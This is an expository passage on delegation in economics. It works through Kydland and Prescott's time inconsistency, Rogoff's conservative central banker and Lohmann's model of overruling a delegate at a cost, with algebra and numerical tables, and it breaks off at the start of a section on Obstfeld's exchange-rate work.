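# Appointing a Delegate More Cautious Than the Principal

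## Why a principal may not want a delegate who thinks as it does

In delegation, one person or body, the principal, hands a decision to another, the delegate, who decides on the principal's behalf. (Economists usually call the delegate an agent.) Legislatures delegate to regulators, presidents to ministers, and governments to central banks. Economists and political scientists have long asked whether a principal should pick a delegate who wants the same things it does. The best-known argument that it sometimes should not comes from the theory of central banking. Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) showed that a society can gain from a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

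A principal usually delegates because the delegate knows more or has more time. A delegate who shares the principal's preferences will use that extra knowledge as the principal would have, while any difference in preferences can only pull the decision away from what the principal wanted. Political scientists call the resulting preference for like-minded delegates the ally principle. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) reviews the standard models behind the principle and finds that they support it provided that the candidates are fully informed and differ only in their politics. The paper then drops a different assumption, that an agency acts as one person. In its model, a subordinate drafts the policy and changing it takes the boss effort, so the outcome drifts towards the subordinate's view. A principal who cannot replace the staff therefore does best with a boss who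 leans the opposite way from them.

The case for a cautious delegate differs from that exception, which is about offsetting one bias with another. Other people often have to act before the delegate decides, on a guess about the decision, and their guess depends on who the delegate is. The ally principle leaves this out because it assumes that only the decision itself matters.

### A plan its maker will want to abandon

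A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when its maker adopts it, but the maker will want to abandon it when the time comes to act. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the problem its standard form, with a flood plain as one example. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, but if people do, it will want to protect them.

Suppose households would gain 30 in total from living on the plain, dams would cost the government 50, and floods would do 80 of damage to a settled plain without dams. The government wants to maximize the total of these gains and losses. An empty plain is worth 0 and a settled, protected one is worth 30 − 50 = −20, so the government announces that it will build no dams. But once the houses are there, it would rather spend 50 on dams than let floods do 80 of damage. The households expect this, so they build despite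 the announcement, and the government then builds the dams.

Handing the decision to a like-minded official changes nothing, because that official also compares 50 of spending with 80 of damage. An official who counts every unit of public spending double compares 100 with 80 and refuses to spend. If households know this, they stay away, and the government ends up 20 better off by its own reckoning for having appointed someone who would make what it regards as the wrong decision. But if some households settle anyway, this official allows 80 of damage to save 50.

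Nobody in the story is weak-willed or malicious. Kydland and Prescott said explicitly that their argument does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil", and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it was that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. The problem does not depend on changing preferences either. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for the pair's Nobel prize, separates it from an older literature on saving in which plans fail because preferences shift over time. In the flood plain, the government wants the same things throughout, but its situation changes once the households have moved.

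The same problem arises in taxation. A government that wants people to save should promise a moderate tax on capital. Once people have saved, taxing those savings can't discourage them, so the government would like to tax capital as heavily as it can and spare wages. People who expect this save nothing, so the whole tax burden falls on wages.

### Inflation, and a small model of it

Monetary policy is the case that economists have worked out most fully, and it needs a little algebra. Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, and they build in the inflation they expect. Once they have signed, higher inflation makes labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more and output rises. Oudiz and Sachs (1985), in *International Policy Coordination in Dynamic Macroeconomic Models*, describe what follows: policymakers have an incentive to expand the economy after the wage bargains, and wage setters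 anticipate it by asking for more. A standard model captures this in two lines. The first is how the economy works:

y = π − πᵉ + ε

Here y is output, measured as the distance from its normal level, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation the public expected when it set wages. Inflation affects output only through the surprise, π − πᵉ. The term ε is a supply shock, such as an unforeseen jump in the price of oil, which moves output directly and to which policy should respond. It is zero on average and has variance σ², so a large σ² means an economy prone to big shocks. The policymaker sees ε before choosing π, but the public sets wages without seeing it.

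The second line is society's loss, the quantity that a well-meaning policymaker tries to keep small:

L = (y − k)² + χπ²

Here k is how far above normal the policymaker would like output to be, and χ (chi) is the weight on inflation relative to output. Squaring means that misses in either direction count and that large ones count disproportionately. This version sets the ideal inflation rate at zero for convenience, but π can also be read as the distance from whatever rate is best.

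Why should k be above zero? Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, point to income taxes and unemployment benefits, which lead people to work less than would be efficient, so that normal output is too low. They also note that surprise inflation brings in revenue and shrinks the real value of government debt, which would tempt a policymaker who had no interest in jobs at all. (Their own model uses unemployment in place of output, and their k is a fraction of the normal unemployment rate, so the letters do not match across the two versions.)

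Now let the policymaker choose. It takes πᵉ and ε as given, since wages are already fixed, and raises inflation until a little more would cost as much as the extra output is worth. The result is

π = (πᵉ + k − ε) / (1 + χ)

Suppose k = 2, χ = 1 and there are no shocks. The policymaker promises zero inflation, and the public believes it. Keeping the promise gives y = 0 and a loss of 4. Breaking it with inflation of 1 gives y = 1 and a loss of 2. So the policymaker breaks it, and a public that understands this will not expect zero inflation. If people expect inflation of 1, the policymaker's best choice is 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it is 1.75. Expectations settle at 2, where the policymaker's best choice matches what people expect. Output is then back at its normal level and the loss is 8, twice the loss from keeping a promise that the public believed.

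If the policymaker delivered zero inflation at that point, output would fall 2 below normal, because wages are already set for inflation of 2, and the loss would be 16. The policymaker therefore inflates just to keep output at normal. Barro and Gordon remark that advising a policymaker in this position to keep prices stable is like advising a firm to produce more from the same inputs.

With the shocks back in, the general solution is

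π = k/χ − ε/(1 + χ)  and  y = χε/(1 + χ)

The term k/χ is the inflation bias, the extra inflation that results because the public expects the policymaker to give in to temptation. The temptation k raises inflation but not output. The ε terms are the useful part of policy, the response that softens the effect of shocks on output. With χ = 1, if an oil shock would have cut output by 2, the policymaker accepts one more point of inflation and output falls by 1 instead.

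The average loss under this policymaker is k² + k²/χ + σ²χ/(1 + χ). The first term comes from the wish for extra output, which no monetary policy can satisfy on average. The last is the loss that shocks cause even after the best possible response. A policymaker who could commit in advance to responding only to shocks would avoid the middle term, k²/χ. A like-minded delegate has the same k and χ and faces the same fixed wages, so it produces the same avoidable loss.

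Kydland and Prescott admitted that economists still disputed whether people forecast inflation rationally, but argued that partial foresight is enough to cause trouble. The example supports this. If the public never expects inflation of more than 1, the policymaker gets some extra output, but the loss is 4.5, which is still worse than the loss of 4 from keeping the promise.

A better objection is that governments set policy year after year and have a reputation to protect. In a companion paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) found that concern for reputation can partly replace a formal rule. The result lies between the ideal outcome and the inflationary one, and is closer to the inflationary one when the policymaker discounts the future heavily. In a 1986 conference paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility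 Problems*, Rogoff thought reputation fragile, since these models usually also allow an outcome in which it never develops.

Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules that Congress would pass and that would take effect only after two years. These rules deal with the temptation, but Rogoff objects to writing policy into law because no drafter can foresee every shock. A person can respond to unforeseen events, which explains the interest in choosing the right person.

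### Four things "more cautious" can mean

A delegate can be more cautious than the principal in several senses, and an argument for appointing a delegate who is cautious in one sense may not apply to another.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| The weight on one harm | A central banker would give up two points of output to avoid a point of inflation, where the government would give up one. |
| The target | A central banker aims at 1 percent inflation where the government aims at 2, and minds a miss of a given size equally. |
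| The estimate of the danger | A minister puts the chance of severe climate damage at 60 percent and the president puts it at 30, though they agree on what to do in either event. |
| Aversion to risk | A trustee prefers a sure return of 3 percent to an even chance of 0 or 8, where the fund's members would take the gamble. |

Rogoff's banker is of the first kind, sharing the government's target and its picture of the economy and differing only in having a larger χ. So is a delegate who is cautious in the plain sense of giving more weight than the principal does to avoiding one kind of harm. The caution can apply to only one kind, because a banker who is unusually careful about inflation is therefore unusually relaxed about lost output. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, calls this banker "weight-conservative" and uses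 "inflation target-conservative" for the second kind, whose target is lower.

A delegate may be more cautious than the principal because it thinks the danger is larger or because it minds the harm more, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) study a principal and experts who want the same outcome but start with different beliefs about the state of the world, as when candidates to run a green transition disagree about how severe the climate threat is. In their model, an outsider who sees only how often the expert picks each option cannot work out both the expert's beliefs and preferences. The distinction still matters to whoever makes the appointment, because new evidence should move an official who merely thinks the danger is larger but may not move one who minds the harm more.

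Risk aversion, in the technical sense, means preferring a sure thing to a gamble with the same average result. An official can be risk-averse without being especially worried about any particular harm. The squared terms in L already make both the government and the banker dislike spread in outcomes. Raising χ makes the banker dislike swings in inflation more, but it also makes the banker dislike steady inflation more.

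A principal may also want such a delegate for different reasons. One is to get more information. Ilinov and colleagues show that an expert who starts out less sure than the principal about the right course will investigate more thoroughly. Another is to influence others, since a rival or negotiating partner may concede more to a delegate who is harder to please than the principal. The third is to bind oneself, by giving the decision to someone who will be less tempted than the principal.

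## Rogoff's conservative central banker

A government that knows it will be tempted to inflate can delegate the decision to someone who will be less tempted. Rogoff found that the government should choose a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does but still cares about output. Both results follow from the small model of inflation and output when the banker's preferences differ from the government's.

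Call the banker's weight on inflation w. The banker tries to keep (y − k)² + wπ² small, while society goes on judging the outcome by (y − k)² + χπ², and so does the government when it makes the appointment. They agree about everything else. A like-minded banker has w = χ. A conservative one has a w greater than χ, or what Rogoff called "too large" a weight, using the quotation marks himself. (His article has employment where this version has output.)

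The government appoints the banker before firms and workers agree on wages, and everybody knows what sort of person it has chosen. After that, events follow the same order as in the earlier model. Rogoff assumed that the government cannot reverse the appointment in the meantime.

### What the banker does

The banker faces the same choice as the policymaker in the earlier model, with w in place of χ, and so sets

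π = (πᵉ + k − ε) / (1 + w)

Wage setters can do this calculation too. They do not know the shock, but it is zero on average, so they expect inflation of πᵉ = (πᵉ + k)/(1 + w). The solution is πᵉ = k/w. Putting that back into the banker's choice gives

π = k/w − ε/(1 + w)  and  y = εw/(1 + w)

The inflation bias is now k/w, compared with k/χ under a like-minded banker. With χ = 1 and k = 1 (k was 2 in the earlier example), average inflation is 1 under a like-minded banker, 0.5 under a banker with w = 2, and 0.25 under one with w = 4. Average output is at its normal level whoever is in charge, so in this model lower inflation does not reduce it.

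The drawback is that a more conservative banker does less to stabilize output after a shock. In the earlier example of an oil shock that would cut output by 2, the like-minded banker accepts one more point of inflation and output falls by 1. The banker with w = 4 lets inflation rise by only 0.4, so output falls by 1.6. A banker who cares only about inflation lets output fall by the full 2.

A stricter central banker gives steadier prices and less steady output. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, drew the testable implication that among countries with similar shocks but bankers of differing strictness, those with steadier inflation should have more variable output.

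### Why stricter than the government

To choose a banker, the government has to average over all the shocks that might occur. Society's expected loss under a banker with weight w is

k² + σ²w²/(1 + w)² + χk²/w² + χσ²/(1 + w)²

Again, no banker can change the first term, k². The third, χk²/w², is the loss from the inflation bias, and it shrinks quickly as w grows. The two terms with σ² are society's losses from shocks, one through output and the other through inflation. They sum to σ²(w² + χ)/(1 + w)², which is smallest at w = χ, because a banker with society's preferences splits every shock between output and inflation as society would.

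If χ, k and σ² all equal 1, a banker slightly stricter than the government, with w raised from 1 to 1.1, lowers the loss from the inflation bias from 1 to 0.826, a reduction of about 0.174. The loss from shocks rises from 0.5 to about 0.501, so the reduction is some 150 times the increase.

This asymmetry does not depend on the particular numbers. The loss from shocks is at its minimum when w = χ, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so a small step away barely raises the loss. The loss from the inflation bias, however, falls steeply there as the banker becomes stricter. The gain is therefore first-order (proportional to the size of the step), while the added loss from shocks is second-order (proportional to its square). Economists call such results envelope theorems, and Rogoff used one to make his case. A government with any temptation to inflate gains from appointing a banker at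 least a little stricter than itself, however bad the shocks are.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to a banker who cares only about inflation. This banker produces no inflation bias, so the loss from bias is at its minimum of zero, and a small bias would barely raise it. If the banker instead has w = 20, average inflation rises to 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to society's loss, but the loss from shocks falls from 1 to 0.909. As long as shocks occur, society therefore always gains from making such a banker slightly less strict.

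The best banker lies between the extremes, at the point where a further increase in w would cost as much in the handling of shocks as it saves in inflation bias:

σ²(w − χ)/(1 + w)³ = χk²/w³

Multiplying both sides by w³ gives σ²(w − χ)[w/(1 + w)]³ = χk². The left side is zero at w = χ and grows without limit as w increases, while the right side is constant. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, which is finite and greater than χ.

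With χ = k = σ² = 1 the condition becomes w³(w − 1) = (1 + w)³. The solution is about 3.24, where both sides come to roughly 76.2. The table gives the losses for that banker and several others. (Every total includes k² = 1, and rounding puts the sum for the best banker out by 0.01.)

| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Cost of inflation bias | Cost of shocks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
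| Like-minded banker, w = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| w = 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.81 |
| Best cautious banker, w = 3.24 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.73 |
| w = 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.84 |
| Infinitely strict banker | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Perfect rule | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The perfect rule in the last row, π = −ε/(1 + χ), combines the like-minded banker's response to shocks with zero inflation on average. The government cannot bind itself to this rule here. If it could, it would not need a banker with particular tastes, and Debelle and Fischer remark that a technical institute could carry out the rule. The best cautious banker closes about three-quarters of the gap between the like-minded banker and the rule.

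The government does not have to find the ideal banker, at least with shocks of this size, because any banker with a w between 2 and 10 keeps society's loss at or below 1.84. That is reassuring, since the government cannot determine a candidate's w from a curriculum vitae.

### The more the unexpected matters, the less caution to buy

The margin for error disappears when shocks are larger. Raising σ² from 1 to 4, which doubles the size of a typical shock, lowers the best w to about 1.89. The next table compares these two cases with a calmer economy.

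| Shock variance σ² | Best w | Like-minded | Best cautious | Infinitely strict | Perfect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.98 | 2.13 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 4.00 | 3.47 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

In the calm economy, the infinitely strict banker is nearly as good as the best one, so a government that wanted to keep things simple could appoint one and lose little. When σ² = 4, the infinitely strict banker is worse than the like-minded one. The two are equally good when σ² = k²(1 + χ)/χ, which is 2 in this example. When σ² = 4, any banker with w above about 5.6 also leaves society worse off than the like-minded banker would. The w = 10 banker, a reasonable choice in the first table, now produces a loss of 4.35, compared with 4.00 for the like-minded banker.

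A larger temptation has the opposite effect. For a given χ, the best w depends only on the ratio of σ² to k², so doubling k changes it as much as cutting the variance of shocks to a quarter. If k is zero, the best w is χ and the government should appoint a like-minded banker. The case for a cautious banker depends on a temptation that the government would otherwise give in to. Wanting a stricter banker simply because inflation is harmful is a different argument, since χ already accounts for that harm.

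In a 1986 conference paper, Rogoff used the example of a war to show the danger of a central bank that cares only about inflation. A country at war may have to raise money quickly and would benefit from inflation that shrinks the real value of its existing debt. The bank would refuse to allow that inflation, and the refusal might do great harm. The variance σ² covers shocks of a known kind whose size nobody knows in advance. If there may also be shocks of kinds that nobody has thought of, that is a further reason to choose a banker with some willingness to compromise on inflation, though the formula can't be used to work out how much.

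Real central banks also run this risk. In *Rethinking Central Bank Design*, a 2016 lecture, Rogoff described the European Central Bank's rigid inflation target as a very powerful way to hold down inflation expectations. But he said it can make business cycles larger if the bank gives inflation too much weight and has no escape clause. He also thought central banks were slow to see in the 2008 financial crisis that inflation was by far the smaller evil. This is one economist's view of a much-disputed episode, but it fits his model, in which a weight on inflation that suits ordinary years can be far too heavy in an extraordinary one.

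### The gain comes through other people's expectations

Once wages are fixed, the government would always prefer a different decision from the conservative banker's, and its choice would be better for that year. In the first example, the best banker has w = 3.24. In a year without shocks, the public expects inflation of 0.31, the banker delivers 0.31, and society's loss is 1.10. Facing the same wages, the government would choose inflation of 0.65 and reduce the loss to 0.86.

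Rogoff expected this quarrel. In the 1986 paper, Congress sincerely complains that the conservative banker is not setting interest rates low enough, but it reappoints him because the public will expect lower inflation in the next period if he is in charge. The entire benefit of the appointment comes from what wage setters do before the banker acts.

Changing what the public believes tests this. In the same year without shocks, a like-minded banker whom everyone recognizes as such produces a loss of 2.00. If the government appoints the w = 3.24 banker while the public still thinks the banker is like-minded, wages allow for inflation of 1. The banker delivers 0.47, output falls 0.53 below normal, and the loss is 2.56, so the appointment makes matters worse until people change their minds. If the public instead takes a like-minded banker for a conservative one, the loss is only 0.86. The reputation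 alone brings the whole gain, though it can't last once people see the inflation.

Rogoff credits the economist Matthew Canzoneri with the objection that appointing a central banker for their preferences won't work because the public can never be certain what those preferences are. Rogoff replied that certainty isn't necessary. People can sort candidates by their statements, career choices and associates, much as voters do with politicians, and it is enough if some groups of candidates are more likely than others to include strict ones.

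Suppose wage setters think the new banker is equally likely to have w = 3.24 or to be like-minded. Expected inflation is then 0.58, and the loss is 1.60 if the banker turns out to be conservative and 1.25 if like-minded. If everyone were sure the banker was like-minded, expected inflation would be 1 and the loss 2.00. A half-credible appointment therefore still helps, but less than a fully credible one, and it causes a mild recession if the banker turns out to be conservative.

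Rogoff also suggested choosing a central banker for patience. Where concern for reputation restrains policymakers, a banker who gives unusual weight to the future has more to lose by creating surprise inflation. A long term of office might have a similar effect on someone of ordinary patience. Either banker could dislike inflation no more than the government does, and so respond to supply shocks in the same way. But the approach relies on reputation, which Rogoff considered fragile.

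One questionable assumption in Rogoff's model is that lower average inflation does not reduce average output. Debelle and Fischer present a model, developed earlier by Debelle, in which the government gets revenue from taxes and from the central bank's creation of money. A strict central bank creates less money, so the government makes up the difference with taxes that discourage production, and average output falls. In that model, a bank that cares only about inflation brings it down to zero, but society may be worse off as a result, even apart from the bank's poor handling of shocks. Debelle and Fischer add that the model may overstate the harm from strictness if inflation does damage that the model leaves out, for instance to productivity.

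The other assumption is that whoever makes the appointment wants what is best for society at that moment, even though it will be tempted later. Dziuda and Pflueger (2025) rebuilt the model with a government that chooses the banker's weight on inflation to maximize its own chance of re-election. Such a government may not want the banker society would pick. Rogoff's argument shows what a far-sighted government would do, but it does not establish how many governments are far-sighted when a vacancy comes up.

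### What Rogoff thought the paper was about

Economists know the article as the one about the conservative central banker, and Rogoff has several times said that this misses its main point. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021), he called the banker "one illustrative example". The main subject was the rules a central bank could adopt to gain credibility against inflation while still being able to respond to shocks. He compared targets for inflation, total spending in the economy, the money supply and interest rates. His central conclusion was that any realistic model contains a trade-off between flexibility and commitment.

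The title supports this reading. An intermediate target is a quantity that a central bank commits to keep on course because it is connected to the things people actually care about, and the "optimal degree of commitment" to such a target is partial. The September 1983 version, a Federal Reserve working paper, had the subtitle "Inflation Gains Versus Stabilization Costs", which Rogoff later dropped. The algebra is nearly the same whether w is a banker's personal dislike of inflation or the strength of the incentive that a law or contract attaches to an inflation target, and the best w is finite either way. Readers understandably remember the banker, because the published abstract opens with the appointment and discusses it until the last sentence, which says that the analysis "also" helps in choosing among targets.

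Rogoff's case against total commitment drew on Milton Friedman's proposal to write a fixed rate of growth for the money supply into the American constitution. Rogoff thinks that would have been a mistake, because Friedman did not foresee the changes in payment systems that later made the demand for money very unstable. Placing only a finite weight on the target would have allowed the central bank to move away from it when it stopped making sense.

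In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2025), Rogoff stressed the idea of an independent institution. Kydland and Prescott had concluded that the remedy for time inconsistency was a rule, and Rogoff asked what would make a powerful president obey one. He was working at the Federal Reserve and doubted that he would have had the idea at a university. Academic economists were unimpressed at first. Robert Barro, at the *Journal of Political Economy*, thought an independent central bank would be a mere veil that the government could lift when it liked. The *American Economic Review* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* both rejected the paper. The *Quarterly Journal* published it only after Lawrence Summers became an editor and asked Rogoff to resubmit it. Rogoff still thinks it is his most famous paper.

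These accounts are compatible, but their emphasis shifted. Inflation was low when Rogoff gave the 2016 lecture and when he prepared, in 2019, the chapter published in 2021. In both, with the financial crisis in mind, he warned against overly rigid central banks and disagreed with economists who held that the right rule eliminates the trade-off between flexibility and commitment. By May 2025, American inflation had surged and subsided, and political pressure on central banks was growing. Rogoff had earlier presented the conservative central banker as an example, but in his slides for a Federal Reserve conference, *Discussion of "Lessons for the FOMC's Monetary Policy Strategy"* (2025), he recommended "conservative" central bankers with a strong commitment to stable inflation as the most robust design.

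The change is smaller than it sounds, because Rogoff had never had much faith in designs meant to work without the right people. In *Interview with Kenneth Rogoff* (Clement 2008), he called any complete "resolution" of the conflict between credibility and stabilization a mirage, and said that institutions and the people who run them matter most.

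## Overruling the delegate at a cost

Rogoff's argument works only if the government leaves the banker alone after firms and workers have agreed on wages. One objection is that it wouldn't, because an independent central bank is a mere veil. Rogoff recalls that his referees reasoned that politics is one long repeated game, so nothing stops the government from interfering when that suits it.

In the earlier example of a year without shocks, the government would gain 0.24 by replacing the inflation chosen by Rogoff's best banker (w = 3.24) with its own choice. The government will overrule the banker if doing so costs nothing. Wage setters foresee this, so they expect the inflation the government would choose. Inflation settles at 1 and the loss at 2, as they would under a like-minded banker.

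The economist Bennett McCallum made a general version of this complaint in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that a government that cannot commit itself to low inflation cannot commit itself to leaving a central bank's contract alone either, so such contracts "merely relocate" the motive for going back on the plan. McCallum also doubted that the original problem was as bad as economists supposed. A central bank can respond to recessions without inflating on average, he argued, so nothing forces it to accept an inflation bias. This is arithmetically possible, but a bank that takes wages as given still does better in any one year by inflating, and it needs a reason to refrain.

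Rogoff had already admitted in 1986 that the veil argument was hard to dismiss, but he replied that the protection need not last long. If surprise inflation has only short-lived effects, a central bank is useful even though the legislature can revoke its charter, provided that revoking it takes time. In the United States it takes committee hearings and debate. But he also noticed that procedures cause delay only if somebody wants to use them, and nobody would if every legislator wished to reverse the bank's decision. An explanation of the delay therefore has to include people who lose from inflation, such as creditors, as well as people who gain from it. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, later took this up as an answer to McCallum, showing how political institutions can slow the renegotiation of a delegation, reduce the gains from renegotiating or prevent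 it.

Relocating the problem can therefore help, as long as a government finds it harder to remove a central banker than to raise inflation. In the quiet year above, any cost greater than 0.24 protects the banker. But a cost high enough to protect the banker in every possible year would bring back the drawback of Rogoff's arrangement, which is that the banker does too little when a very large shock hits.

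### Rules with a way out

Economists first addressed this drawback for rules. In a 1989 article in the International Monetary Fund's research journal, Robert Flood and Peter Isard proposed combining a simple rule with an escape clause, so that the policymaker follows the rule in ordinary times but has discretion when a shock exceeds a certain size.

*Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) uses a model based on Flood and Isard's to compare a zero-inflation rule with full discretion, one shock at a time. Discretion softens the shock but creates an inflation bias every year, while the rule does neither. The value of softening a shock grows with the square of its size. In the notation of the small model, discretion does better in a given year when ε² is greater than k²(1 + χ)/χ. With χ = k = 1, that means a shock larger than about 1.4 in either direction.

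Deciding when an emergency has arrived is difficult. Rogoff pointed out that even an exception for wartime would raise the question of what counts as a war, and that people would abuse a vaguer clause. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, argues that a rule about when the policymaker may use discretion is itself a commitment, and that the policymaker will want to use discretion every time. He compares the rule to the order in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince* to do just as one pleases, except that the rule applies only in emergencies. If nobody can enforce the list of emergencies, one remedy is to let the policymaker use discretion whenever it likes but penalize it each time.

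### Lohmann's model, step by step

In 1992 the political scientist Susanne Lohmann applied this idea to Rogoff's banker. In her model, the government appoints a strict central banker and can overrule the banker's decision at a fixed override cost c, which represents whatever the government loses in politics, money or reputation. Some governments have this power in law. Australia's treasurer, for example, can overrule the Reserve Bank of Australia, and a 2023 proposal to remove the power failed.

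The government first chooses the banker, and everybody knows w and c. Firms and workers then agree on wages. Next, the shock arrives, and both the banker and the government see it. The banker announces a rate of inflation, and the government either accepts it or incurs c and sets inflation itself.

The way to solve such a model is to start from the last step. Let X stand for πᵉ + k − ε, which is the inflation that would lift output all the way to the level k that the government would like. Left to itself, the government would go 1/(1 + χ) of the way to X. The strict banker goes only 1/(1 + w) of the way. By overruling, the government would reduce the loss by

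X²(w − χ)² / [(1 + χ)(1 + w)²]

This gain increases with the square of X, and a bad shock makes X large. The government will pay c if the gain is larger than c, which happens when

|πᵉ + k − ε| > (1 + w)√(c(1 + χ)) / (w − χ)

Below this threshold the threat to overrule is empty, and the banker behaves as Rogoff's banker would. Above it, the banker has to choose between being stubborn and getting the government's inflation rate, or moving far enough towards that rate that overruling is no longer worth c. The second is better by the banker's own standards. Lossani, Natale and Tirelli (1996), in *Macroeconomics and Politics Revisited*, write out the resulting rule, which in the notation used here is

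π = (πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + χ) − √(c/(1 + χ))

when X is positive. When X is negative, the last term has a plus sign. The banker starts from the government's preferred inflation and stops short of it by a fixed distance, which is larger when overruling is more expensive.

With χ = k = 1, w = 3.24 and c = 2, the threshold is 4.24 × 2/2.24, or about 3.8. Since the public expects inflation of 0.31, X is 1.31 in a year without shocks, so the banker gives in only if a shock would cut output by more than about 2.5. The table shows what the banker does over several years.

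| Shock ε | Banker's inflation if nobody could overrule | Government's preferred inflation | Inflation the banker sets | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.78 | 1.65 | 0.78 | −1.53 |
| −3 | 1.02 | 2.15 | 1.15 | −2.15 |
| −5 | 1.49 | 3.15 | 2.15 | −3.15 |
| −8 | 2.20 | 4.65 | 3.65 | −4.65 |

After the shock of −2, the government would gain 1.5 by overruling the banker, less than the 2 it would lose by doing so, so it lets the banker's decision stand. After the shock of −5, it would gain 5.6 by overruling if the banker kept inflation at 1.49. The banker therefore raises inflation to 2.15, which leaves the government exactly 2 worse off than at its preferred inflation rate, so it has no reason to overrule. A favourable shock would have to exceed about 5.1 before the government threatened to push inflation down, because it is ordinarily tempted to push inflation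 up.

Wage setters expect slightly higher inflation because they know the banker will sometimes give way, and nearly all of these concessions raise inflation. If shocks are normally distributed with variance 1, the banker gives way about once in 150 years, and expected inflation rises from 0.3086 to 0.3094. With a variance of 4, the banker gives way about one year in nine, and expected inflation is 0.34.

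In this model the government never overrules the banker, and so never incurs c, because the banker can calculate exactly how much to concede and always concedes just enough. This relies on a small technical assumption that a government with nothing to gain or lose by overruling leaves the decision alone. Geraats (2007) notes in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique* that there would be no equilibrium without it. A record without dismissals or vetoes is therefore poor evidence that a central bank does as it pleases, since a bank that always gives way in time could have the same record.

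Lossani, Natale and Tirelli think that the model describes the Federal Reserve well. Citing historical and statistical work, they say that politicians press the Fed harder in bad times and that the Fed then has more difficulty resisting, while in normal times it runs its own policy. The model predicts this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if the Fed's own officials agreed with the politicians that a recession called for lower interest rates.

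### How high the cost should be

Lohmann's main result is that the government does best by appointing a banker stricter than itself and setting an override cost that is above zero but finite.

If the cost of overruling is zero, the banker has to give the government everything it wants. The banker's own preferences then make no difference, and society gets the same outcome as it would with a banker who shared its preferences. Rogoff had already proved that society does better with a suitably strict banker whom nobody can overrule. The remaining step is to show that some finite cost is better still than making the banker impossible to overrule.

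Suppose the cost of overruling the banker is so high that the banker concedes extra inflation only when X passes a large threshold T. Output is then so low that society would welcome more inflation. With the w = 3.24 banker, a small concession is worth about 1.06 × T per point of extra inflation in that year. But it also makes wage setters expect more inflation in all the other years. If the banker concedes one point in one year out of a thousand, society loses about 2.2 in total over the thousand years from these higher expectations, whatever the size of T. The gain increases with T and the loss does not, so in this example the concession is worth making whenever T exceeds about 2.1, which corresponds to a shock that would cut output by about 0.8.

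The argument requires a temptation, since with k = 0 a like-minded banker is best and there is nothing to protect the banker from. It also requires that shocks can be large. If they can be of any size, some finite cost always beats an infinite one. If they have a ceiling, any cost above a certain level has the same effect as an infinite one, and the proof works only if the worst shock is bad enough to pass the break-even point. The model also assumes that the override cost is the same every year and that the banker knows it.

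The table shows how the w = 3.24 banker performs at different override costs when shocks follow a bell curve. The second and third columns are for the calmer economy.

| Override cost c | Years in which the banker gives way | Average inflation | Society's loss, σ² = 1 | Society's loss, σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1.00 | 2.500 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 0.51 | 1.787 | 3.51 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.38 | 1.719 | 3.46 |
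| 1 | 9% | 0.32 | 1.724 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.31 | 1.734 | 3.57 |
| Infinite | none | 0.31 | 1.735 | 3.65 |

In the calmer economy, the best override cost lowers the loss by only 0.016 compared with complete protection. Setting the cost too high there does very little harm, but setting it too low does a lot. In the economy with bigger shocks, the reduction is 0.19. The w = 3.24 banker is too strict for that economy, where the best w under complete protection is 1.89. But with an override cost of 0.5, this banker gives a loss of 3.46, very slightly below the 3.47 from the w = 1.89 banker with complete protection. So the power to overrule also insures the government against misjudging the candidate or the economy.

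Assuming that shocks are normally distributed probably understates the benefit of being able to overrule the delegate, because it makes very large shocks extremely rare. Rogoff suggests that one could read the escape clause in Lohmann's and Flood and Isard's work as a provision for events to which nobody can assign probabilities.

In the model, the government shares society's preferences and overrules the banker only because of a bad shock. A real government may also want a boom before an election. That desire increases k, which raises X just as a bad shock does, so a banker facing a credible threat of being overruled has to concede to both. A cost of overruling low enough to let a government respond to a crisis may also be low enough to let it create a boom before an election.

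Overruling a delegate may also have consequences that last beyond the year. Haubrich and Ritter criticize escape-clause models, including Lohmann's, for treating the choice as static. In the first version of their model, a government that has not committed to a rule can still do so next year, which gives it a reason to wait. With k = 1 and a weight of 2 on inflation, a permanent rule beats permanent discretion, yet the government declines to commit in 30 percent of years, whenever the current shock is larger than about 1.02. They expect the same reasoning to make governments slow to abandon a rule they already have. When both committing and reneging are costly, the policy in force depends on history as well as current conditions. A government may therefore keep a delegate through a crisis in which it would not have appointed one.

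### When the same cost allows several outcomes

Obstfeld found a more serious problem when he studied the European Monetary System, in which countries fixed their exchange rates against one another but could change them if they accepted the political damage. A devaluation raises prices at home, so it corresponds to inflation in the small model.

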